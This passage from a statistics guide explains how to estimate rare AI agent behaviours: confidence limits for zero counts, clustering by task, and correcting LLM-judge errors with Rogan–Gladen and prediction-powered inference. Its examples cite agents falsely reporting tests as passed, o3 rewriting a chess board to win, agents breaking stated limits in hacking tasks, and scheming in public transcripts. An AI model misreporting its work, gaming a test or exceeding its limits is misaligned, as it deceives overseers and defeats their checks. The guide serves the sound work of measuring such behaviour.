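Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 0 of 1,200, the upper limit is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 0.31%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side, which replaces 3.00 with 3.69. A one-sided limit is reasonable here because the lower limit is zero, but the team should say which limit it used.

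The same calculation gives an upper limit of 22% for a behaviour seen in 0 of 12 runs and 0.025% for one seen in 0 of 12,000. A researcher could truthfully write "never observed" in both cases, although the second upper limit is almost a thousand times lower.

The upper limit is also easier to judge as a number of false test reports. At a rate of 0.25%, a million uses of the agent would produce 2,500. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 1,200 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 0.25%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the team would have an 89% chance of seeing no false reports in 1,200 runs, yet a million uses would still produce about 100. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

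The first observed case shows that a behaviour occurs, but gives only a vague idea of how often. The blog post *First time seeing a rare event* explains that the Jeffreys interval after one case in *N* runs is about 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N*. For 1 case in 1,200 runs, the upper limit is more than 40 times the lower one.

The team should also fix the number of runs in advance. If it stops at the first case, on run *N*, and reports 1/*N* as the rate, it will overestimate on average, because an early case gives a very high figure. With a true rate of 0.1%, these estimates would average about 0.7%.

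### How precise an estimate of a rare behaviour should be

A margin of error of one percentage point is tight for a rate of 40% but useless for a rate of 0.1%, so McGrath and Burke divide the margin by the rate to get a relative margin. For 18 of 1,200, the Wilson interval extends about 0.7 percentage points on either side of its centre, which is 47% of the observed rate of 1.5%. They suggest aiming for a relative margin of 50% or less and consider anything above 100% unacceptable.

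For a relative margin *r* and an expected rate *p*, the Wald formula gives the required sample size:

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*r*² × *p*)

| Expected rate | Units for ±50% of the rate | For ±20% | For ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3,800,000 |

For the same relative margin *r*, each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many units. This is because multiplying the formula by *p* gives the expected number of cases, which is about 3.84/*r*² for any rare behaviour. The team needs roughly 15 cases for a margin of ±50% of the rate, 96 for ±20% and 384 for ±10%.

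To use the table, a team has to guess the rate before collecting data. An order of magnitude is enough to choose a row, but a wrong row can leave the team with too few cases. A team that expects 1% and plans 1,500 runs can expect only one or two cases if the true rate is 0.1%.

McGrath and Burke also conclude that the common intervals perform similarly once the relative margin is 50% or less. The Wald interval fails worst in samples that are too small to give a useful estimate with any method. This is useful for planning a study, but it doesn't help a researcher who already has a small sample. Their results still support using the Wilson interval. For a rate of 1%, it needs about 2,600 units to keep coverage within one percentage point of 95% and the relative margin below 50%, while the Wald interval needs 8,000. Clopper–Pearson needs 10,000, though that is because the criterion also excludes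 coverage that is too high.

### When the flags fall in a few tasks

All these formulas treat the 1,200 runs as independent, but the team ran its agent 20 times on each of 60 tasks. Suppose the 18 flags fall in only five tasks, with 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 flags. Some tasks would then evidently provoke the behaviour much more than others, so a different sample of 60 tasks could have given a very different total.

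A clustered standard error allows for this by measuring how much the totals vary from task to task. At a rate of 1.5%, each task would have 20 × 0.015 = 0.3 flags on average. The five tasks with flags exceed this by 5.7, 4.7, 3.7, 1.7 and 0.7, and the squares of these differences add up to 71.65. Each of the other 55 tasks falls short by 0.3, which adds 55 × 0.09 = 4.95, for a total of 76.6. A small correction of 60/59, needed because the average comes from the same data, raises it to 77.9. The clustered standard error is

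√77.9 / 1,200 = 0.74 percentage points

compared with 0.35 for independent runs. When every task has the same number of runs, there is a shortcut that gives the same answer: calculate the rate for each task, take the standard deviation of the 60 rates, and divide by √60.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance (the square of the standard error). Here it is (0.736 / 0.351)², or about 4.4. Dividing 1,200 by 4.4 gives an effective sample size of about 273, so these runs are as informative about the overall rate as 273 independent ones. Putting *n* = 273 and *p̂* = 1.5% into the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 0.6% to 3.8%, more than twice as wide as before.

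For *m* runs per task, the design effect is also 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if runs on the same task always have the same result. Here ρ is about 0.18. If ρ stayed there, extra runs on the same 60 tasks could not raise the effective sample size above about 336. Spreading the same 1,200 runs over 300 tasks, with four runs each, would raise it to about 780.

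*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes this as separating execution noise from differences between tasks. In the invented study, about 19% of the variance of the overall rate comes from variation between runs of the same task, and the other 81% comes from the choice of tasks.

Clustering matters even more when the behaviour never appears. If it appears in 0 of 1,200 runs, the clustered standard error is zero and the design effect can't be estimated from the data. If runs on the same task always had the same result, the effective sample size would be the 60 tasks, and the upper limit would be 4.9% instead of 0.25%. With the design effect of 4.4 from the example above, it would be 1.1%. A team that reports a rule-of-three limit for repeated runs should therefore say how many different tasks the runs covered.

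What to treat as a cluster depends on what would change if the team repeated the study. If the team picked 12 software projects at random and then took five tasks from each, the projects are the clusters. If it would always include 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, the languages aren't clusters, because their mix is fixed. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, showed the difference using a maths test whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each sample took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix, they contained it 99% of the time.

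Sometimes a claim concerns only the tasks the team tested. According to NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluators often don't say whether they mean accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. These need different intervals, and two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. If the invented team only wants the agent's rate on these 60 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and the standard error is about 0.32 percentage points. It rises to 0.74 when the claim extends to tasks the team didn't test.

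### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap is an alternative to the formula for the clustered standard error. Li and colleagues used it to put an interval on the 12.6% rate in their study of emails between trading agents. They drew 20 simulations at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, and calculated the rate across all the emails in the draw. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Emails from the same simulation stay together in each draw, so the interval reflects the variation between simulations.

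The published interval is 8.9% to 16.6%. Treating all 2,583 emails as independent would give 11.4% to 13.9%, about a third as wide. The design effect is therefore about 9, so the emails carry roughly as much information as 280 independent ones. One likely reason is that the agents influence each other. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high when its sender had recently received a misaligned email from the same partner.

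Li and colleagues typically ran four simulations with each line-up of models, so the 20 simulations probably contain only about five different line-ups. The wider interval is a reasonable guide to further simulations with these line-ups, but the rate in a market with different models could fall well outside it.

A cluster bootstrap can only resample the clusters in the data, so it becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Qiu tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a maths test with many variants of each question template. Each sample had 100 problems, but the number of templates they came from varied between samples.

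| Templates × variants of each | Coverage when ignoring templates | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. The cluster bootstrap had coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two, and 0% with one. Every resample of a single repository is identical, so the interval has zero width.

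Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This gave coverage of 93% to 98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, where results from ten earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ. The estimate has to come from similar data, because ρ was typically 0.74 for templates but only about 0.04 for repositories. Coverage was as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so a team that reports the share of tasks with at least one flag should not rely on this method without further checks.

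Only five of the 60 clusters in the invented study contain any flags. A cluster bootstrap would give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 3.1%. Its upper limit is below the 3.8% from the adjusted Wilson formula, so Wilson is safer if the concern is that the behaviour may be common. Both methods depend heavily on a few tasks. Without the task that has six flags, the rate would fall from 1.5% to 1.0%.

### Hierarchical models and the debate over error bars

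A hierarchical model gives each task its own rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. This pulls each task's estimate towards the average, an effect called partial pooling. A task with 6 flags in 20 runs gets an estimated rate somewhat below 30%, and a task with none gets a rate slightly above zero because the behaviour occurs in other tasks. The interval for the overall rate reflects variation both between runs and between tasks.

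Such models have become central to a debate about AI evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) helped start the debate by showing how to calculate standard errors for language model tests, including clustered standard errors for related questions. Many researchers still don't follow this advice. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

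Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agreed that evaluations need error bars but objected to using Miller's method on small samples. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. In their simulations of independent questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior.

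For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered intervals also had the wrong coverage in small samples, and that only a Bayesian hierarchical model did well at every sample size. However, the test favoured that model, because they generated the artificial data from the same model and priors they used to analyse it. Real task rates may follow a different pattern. In the invented study, nearly all tasks have no flags and a few have many, which a model built around a smooth bell curve may fit poorly.

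Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) made a broader case for hierarchical models in *HiBayES* and released software to fit them. They expect evaluations of AI agents to produce very little data, sometimes fewer than 20 results each, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. They argue that Miller's methods need more data than that and can't easily handle runs grouped within tasks, which are themselves grouped within subject areas.

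The prior in a Bayesian model matters most when there are few clusters, which is also when a team most wants the model's help. The usual objection to Bayesian models is that the prior is subjective, and Luettgau and colleagues rightly reply that researchers state their priors openly, so others can criticise them. In one of their examples, however, the interval for overall performance must depend heavily on the prior, because there are only two subject areas to learn from. The evaluated model answered 84% of reasoning questions and 47% of coding questions correctly, a difference of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale that the analysis uses. The prior for the standard deviation between subject areas put 95% of its probability below 0.2.

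Newer work still favours hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, compared them with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning effort matters were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This is an advantage, but a strong prior could also make estimates stable without making them accurate.

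The statistical models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication that NIST's announcement summarises, also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. They were more consistent when repeating a table question than when repeating a fallacy question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. A team would therefore learn more about performance on the table questions by adding new ones than by repeating old ones.

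With hundreds of tasks and plenty of cases, clustered standard errors, the cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical model should give similar intervals, so the simplest method is good enough. With fewer than about 20 clusters, a team should either take the within-cluster correlation, ρ, from earlier results or fit a hierarchical model with at least two reasonable priors, and report all the intervals if they clearly differ between priors. A team with only one cluster can make claims only about that cluster.

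### When an interval is the wrong tool

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from drawing units at random. It doesn't account for a judge that misses cases, a task set harder than ordinary work, or a new version of the agent.

Some claims involve no sampling. If a researcher asks all 40 nurses on a hospital ward whether they have considered leaving, and 14 say yes, "14 of 40" is the answer for that ward. An interval of 22% to 50% would suggest doubt about a number that the researcher knows. If the researcher asks a random sample of the nurses instead, the usual standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of nurses asked and *N* is the number on the ward. Asking 30 of the 40 would halve the usual standard error.

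A count needs no confidence interval when it only describes the runs observed, but it needs one when it is used to estimate how often the behaviour would occur if the test were repeated many times. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate would be 11% to 35%.

Convenience samples are more dangerous, because the resulting interval looks scientific. The search of public posts for signs of scheming found nearly 700 cases in 183,420 transcripts, for which the Wilson formula gives an interval of 0.35% to 0.41%. But users chose which transcripts to post, so collecting ten times as many would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the rate in ordinary use. In such cases, researchers should report the count, explain how they obtained the material, and leave out the interval.

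## Correcting a rate for coding mistakes

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that the judge coded every transcript correctly. Judges and human coders both make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, the measured rate can be more than twice the true rate even if the judge codes 99% of transcripts correctly.

### Why high agreement is not enough

The error in a rate depends on both the number of disagreements between coders and their direction. Researchers usually defend their coding by reporting agreement, the share of units that two coders, or a judge and a human, coded the same way. Agreement doesn't show the direction. Suppose a judge and a careful human disagree about 20 of 1,000 transcripts, so they agree on 98%. If the judge wrongly flagged ten and missed ten, its rate is exactly right. If it wrongly flagged all 20 and the true rate is 1%, its rate is 3%.

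Human coders can also agree on most items and still arrive at different rates. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently checked 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent for defects. They agreed on 72 conversations (90%), but one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%).

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if coders agree no more often than they would by chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate individual criticisms in reviews of research papers. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28, because chance agreement is high when most criticisms are correct. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, was 0.82 for the same ratings. Neither statistic shows whether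 the share of correct criticisms is too high or too low. Coders can also make the same mistake. If two engineers both treat a syntax check as a test run, they will agree perfectly and miss the same false reports.

To correct a rate, a team needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). Suppose the judge in the invented study has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and eight of the 1,200 transcripts truly contain a false test report. The judge will flag about six of the eight and 1% of the other 1,192, or about 12. Two-thirds of its 18 flags will therefore be wrong. It will still classify nearly 99% of the transcripts correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify about 99.3% correctly.

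Most of the judge's mistakes here are false positives, because only eight transcripts contain the behaviour and almost all the others could be wrongly flagged. If 600 of the 1,200 transcripts contained the behaviour, the same judge would miss 120 cases and make only six false flags, so it would report 40.5% instead of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For this judge it is 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%, where 1 is the false positive rate and 20 the miss rate, both in per cent. The judge overcounts behaviours rarer than this and undercounts more common ones.

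### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true rate, *p* the observed rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from true cases that the judge catches and from non-cases that it wrongly flags:

*p* = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

*p* = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

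and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would produce even if the behaviour never occurred. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. If Se + Sp equals 1, the judge flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the formula is undefined.

With an observed rate of 1.5%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimated true rate is 0.005/0.79, or about 0.63%. That is about 7.6 true cases among the 1,200 transcripts. The judge should have flagged about six of them, so about 12 of its 18 flags are probably false.

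The estimate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate | Expected false flags among the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.88% | 0 |
| 99.5% | 1.26% | 6 |
| 99% | 0.63% | 12 |
| 98.5% | 0% | 18 |

At 98.5% specificity, a judge would produce 18 flags from 1,200 transcripts even if none contained the behaviour. At 98%, the formula gives a negative rate, which researchers normally report as zero. A change of half a percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the behaviour appears to exist. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.63% to 0.85%.

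### Uncertainty from the calibration sample

A team rarely knows its judge's error rates, so it estimates them from a calibration sample, a set of units that trusted humans have also coded. These estimates have sampling errors of their own. Lee and colleagues include them in the confidence interval. With *n* judged units, *m*₀ known non-cases and *m*₁ known cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

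[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in the observed rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. To make the interval work better in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect answer to each calibration count, add about two flags and two non-flags to the main sample, and shift the interval's centre slightly.

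Suppose the judge wrongly flagged two of 200 known non-cases and caught 20 of 25 known cases. The corrected 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.6%, compared with 0.95% to 2.36% for the uncorrected Wilson interval. About 84% of the variance in the numerator comes from uncertainty in the specificity and almost none from uncertainty in the sensitivity. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, the interval would run from 0% to about 1.7%.

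In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the intervals of Lee and colleagues contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never did. The simulated true rates rose in steps of five percentage points, so the results provide little evidence about behaviours that occur in 1% or 2% of runs.

Lee and colleagues also worked out how to divide a calibration sample to make the interval as short as possible. For an accurate judge, the best ratio of non-cases to cases is about

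*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

For the invented study, this is 65.7 × 0.22, or about 15 non-cases for every case. The approximation assumes that the observed rate is close to the true one, but most of the flags here are false, so the exact optimum is higher, at about 39 to 1. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates first with a pilot of about ten units of each kind. Ten non-cases are too few to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 95%, but for a behaviour this rare, most of the effort will still go to non-cases under the formula.

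Known cases are hard to find. At a true rate of 0.63%, the team would have to read about 4,000 random transcripts to find 25. It could create artificial cases instead, but these may be easier for a judge to spot than real ones. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used artificial cases to develop their LLM judges but left them out of the accuracy figures.

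The team could also estimate the rate directly from its human coders' labels. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to calibrate a judge, and found that calibration is better only if the judge is accurate enough. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though one was on an easier test. By their formula, the invented judge isn't accurate enough either. Calibrating it on randomly chosen transcripts would give an estimate with nearly three times the variance of one from coding those transcripts by hand, even if the judge coded an unlimited number of transcripts.

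Kim and colleagues estimated how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism by having GPT-5.4 judge 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. Kim and colleagues corrected each rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula and calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resampled whole papers and also allowed for uncertainty in GPT-5.4's error rates.

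The corrected rate for pairs from one human and one AI reviewer was 5.1%, with an interval of 0.3% to 9.0%. Reversing the correction gives a raw rate of about 7.5%, so about 40% of the judge's matches were probably false. The published accuracy figures imply that the calibration sample contained 94 pairs that did not match, and that the judge wrongly matched three of them. If it had wrongly matched two, the corrected rate would have been 6.3%, and with four it would have been 3.9%. For pairs from two different AI reviewers, the corrected rate was 20.9%, almost the same as the raw rate, because at that level the judge's false matches and missed matches nearly cancel out.

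A low sensitivity can make intervals very wide even for common behaviours, because the formula magnifies every error in the observed rate. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often language models endorse authoritarian statements, counting an answer only if all three LLM judges agreed. The paper resampled both the answers and the human-labelled examples to calculate its intervals. For EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate was 52.1%, with an interval of 33% to 100%.

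### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Humans code a random sample, and the team subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate in that sample. It then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the main data.

For example, suppose the team randomly samples another 400 transcripts from the same source. The judge flags eight (2%) and humans find four true cases (1%), so the judge overcounts by one percentage point. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 1.5% in the main data gives a corrected rate of 0.5%.

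A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its answers are less informative. It starts from the human rate in the calibration sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's rate in the main data and its rate in the calibration sample. The estimate is just the human rate when λ is 0 and the ordinary PPI estimate when λ is 1. For the invented judge, the best λ would be about 0.25, since most of its flags are false.

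Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with Se + Sp − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46, so the Rogan–Gladen formula multiplied errors in the observed rate by about two to seven.

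Lee and colleagues object that PPI gives biased results when the true rate differs between the calibration sample and the main data. Such differences are common because researchers often deliberately include extra cases in calibration samples. Suppose the team calibrates its judge on 100 known cases and 100 known non-cases. The judge flags 80 of the cases and one of the non-cases, so its rate is 40.5%, compared with 50% for human coding. PPI would then add the 9.5-percentage-point difference to the judge's rate of 1.5% in the main data, for an estimate of 11%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 0.63%, because the share of cases in the calibration sample affects neither sensitivity nor specificity.

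The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration sample is a random part of the data and leave other situations to future work. Their results also show that PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it uses the true rate in the calibration sample. They tested a maximum likelihood method that uses this rate as well as sensitivity and specificity, and it was about as precise as PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only sensitivity and specificity, which makes it less precise when the sample is random but prevents bias when it isn't.

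PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a random calibration sample. Rogan–Gladen is safer for a sample that researchers deliberately filled with cases or took from an earlier study, unless they know each unit's chance of selection and can weight the units accordingly. In Kim and colleagues' calibration sample, about 43% of the pairs matched, far above the 5.1% they estimated for human and AI reviewers, so unweighted PPI would have badly biased their estimate.

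### Reading the flags and auditing the rest

For a rare code, finding the false positives is often easier than estimating how many there are. Suppose two engineers read all 18 flagged transcripts in the invented study and confirm six. The confirmed rate is 6 of 1,200, or 0.5%, and the judge's specificity no longer matters because the engineers have removed its false flags.

The judge may still have missed cases among the 1,182 transcripts it didn't flag. The engineers read a random 300 of these and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could contain the behaviour, or about 12 cases. (An exact calculation, which accounts for the audit having covered a quarter of the unflagged transcripts, gives ten.) The 1,200 transcripts therefore contain between six and about 18 cases, a rate of 0.5% to 1.5%.

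The audit limits the number of missed cases but doesn't show that the judge catches most cases, because the judge's sensitivity would be 100% if it missed none and 33% if it missed 12. To rule out even four missed cases, the engineers would have to read about 620 of the 1,182 unflagged transcripts. The team could fairly write that engineers confirmed six of 18 flags and found no further cases in a random 300 of the 1,182 unflagged transcripts, so up to about 12 cases may remain. A claim about the agent's behaviour in general would need a wider range to allow for the choice of runs and tasks.

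A mechanical check can make the audit much more efficient. Suppose a search of the logs finds no test command in 60 of the runs. If an agent reported passing tests without running any, its run must be among those 60. The engineers can read all 60, which leaves no sampling uncertainty about that form of the behaviour. They would still need a random audit to look for agents that ran some tests and claimed to have run others.

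### Zero counts from an imperfect judge

A coder who misses cases needs to read more transcripts before a count of zero means anything. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that a coder finds a case in any one transcript is *r* × Se. The rule of three therefore applies to *r* × Se instead of *r*, and the number of independent transcripts needed to rule out a rate of *r* is

*n* ≈ 3 / (*r* × Se)

Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to plan their search for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a correct answer left where the agent can read it. They calculated how many transcripts in which no flaw is found would rule out a rate of 5% or more. They assumed that humans catch 80% of flaws, which gives 3/(0.05 × 0.80) = 75 transcripts. For their LLM judges they assumed 50%, which gives 120. Both figures require people to check every flag and remove the false positives.

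Most of the scanners had sensitivities below the assumed 50%, which had seemed cautious. The table shows the sensitivities that Mohl and colleagues measured and the number of transcripts the formula would require at each one.

| Type of flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | Transcripts needed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 70% | 86 | 42% | 143 |
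| Unclear answer format | 25% | 240 | 45% | 134 |
| Answer is easy to guess | 93% | 65 | 44% | 137 |
| Broken tools | 74% | 82 | 17% | 353 |

These sensitivities are also uncertain. Mohl and colleagues estimated that a usable figure needs about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% of them are cases. To save time, they read roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each test and weighted the results to account for each transcript's chance of selection. They still confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, and the interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 74% runs from 42% to 100%. The human reviewers could also see the scanners' answers, which may have influenced their own and made the scanners look more accurate than they are.

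When people will check every flag, it makes sense to accept more false flags to miss fewer cases. For unclear answer formats, counting a case as flagged if either scanner flagged it raised sensitivity to 61%.

Zhang and colleagues studied a judge that checked conversations between customers and an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the judge's pass-or-fail check failed none, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mistakes in tracking the contents of an order. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this zero count, because with an observed rate of zero the numerator is Sp − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

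The team can still set an upper limit on the true rate if it knows the check's minimum sensitivity. With a sensitivity of at least 20%, zero flags in 100 independent conversations would rule out rates above 15%. But this check caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be zero. In that case, no number of unflagged conversations would limit the true rate.

The model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, yet the check failed none of them. The developers had set the check to fail only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. Anyone who reports a zero from an automated judge should first confirm that the output they counted can record the behaviour, for example by running the judge on a few known cases.

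### When error rates do not carry over

Every correction based on sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the calibration sample and in the main data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance if longer answers or a different style make the judge less accurate. Two studies that audited their judges twice suggest that the assumption often fails.

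Liu and colleagues studied how harmful examples in a prompt affect a model's other answers. They first had two people code 320 answers without knowing which prompts had produced them, and a third person resolved the six disagreements. Compared with these labels, the judge had a kappa of 0.871, a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9%.

Even within this audit, one pair of error rates did not suit every group of answers. When the examples were harmful financial advice, the judge labelled 27.5% of answers misaligned and the humans labelled 31.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 31.4%, almost the same as the human rate. When the examples were advice on extreme sports, the judge and the humans both labelled 26.3% misaligned, but the correction would raise the judge's rate to 30.0%, which is too high.

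A second audit covered 80 answers from other experiments in the study, including attempts to talk the model into continuing the harmful pattern. One person confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags but found 20 cases it had missed, so the judge had caught only 41%. Because Liu and colleagues had deliberately included difficult answers, this figure does not estimate the judge's sensitivity in those experiments. The misses were concentrated in certain conditions. Among 16 answers to direct attacks, the human found 14 misaligned and the judge found four, while neither found any in the sampled neutral conditions. Correcting the rates in these experiments with the original 85.1% would probably have left them far too low.

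Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, had the opposite problem, an LLM judge that flagged too many runs. They gave AI agents 30 hacking tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated limit, such as a ban on creating new accounts. A program confirmed violations in 227 of 1,440 runs, where the agent had submitted a secret it could reach only by breaking the limit. The judge read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331.

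The judge's specificity was 65.4% on 100 earlier runs that five people had coded. For a second check, an expert coded 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the main study without seeing the judge's answers. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the unflagged runs. The judge's specificity in this check was 90.5% after weighting for the much larger number of unflagged runs in the main study.

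The second audit estimated the judge's sensitivity at 100%, but it checked only 50 unflagged runs. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the 882 unflagged runs, or about 53, could contain violations. With about 238 true violations among the judge's flags, the sensitivity could be as low as 82%.

Caldwell and colleagues use the uncorrected figures as their main result and present the corrected ones only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the conclusions depend on an assumption. They do this because the judge's mistakes may vary with the type of task, the model or the length of the run, so error rates from one set of runs may not apply to another. Correction can change a model's figure considerably, depending on the error rates used. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the limits in 70.0% of runs before correction and 77.4% after it. With the earlier specificity of 65.4%, the corrected figure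 would have been 90.6%. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 34.4%, 38.1% and 52.7%. The size of the gap is uncertain, but Opus 4.8 is well ahead in all three comparisons.

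## Presenting examples together with rates

Even a well-corrected rate doesn't show readers what the agent wrote. In the invented study, two engineers confirmed six of the judge's 18 flags, so the behaviour occurred in at least six of 1,200 runs. Most teams would print one or two of those six reports beside the rate. Many readers will remember only the examples, so choosing them needs as much care as calculating the rate.

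### What an example can prove

An example shows what a code means in practice. The code "Reports tests as passed that were not run" could describe an agent that fabricated a test log, or one that ended a long summary with a careless "all tests pass". Readers can tell which happened if the example shows the agent's report next to the commands it ran.

Examples also let readers dispute the coding. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticise research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want), discuss a study of language models playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a move may just be a bad one. Any chess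 player could raise that objection, but would need to see one of the moves and not only a percentage.

One verified case proves that the behaviour can occur under the conditions in which it was observed, but doesn't show how common it is. The six false reports would read the same whether they came from 12 runs or 12 million.

A single case also doesn't show that the agent tends to behave this way. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Repetition helps to tell these apart, and it is easy with AI agents because the team can rerun the same task 50 times with the same prompt. If the agent gives a false report in 30 of the reruns, something about that task often provokes it. If it gives none, the 95% upper limit on the rate for that task is about 6%. The team should exclude the original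 run from this count, because that run is why they chose the task.

### How readers weigh cases against numbers

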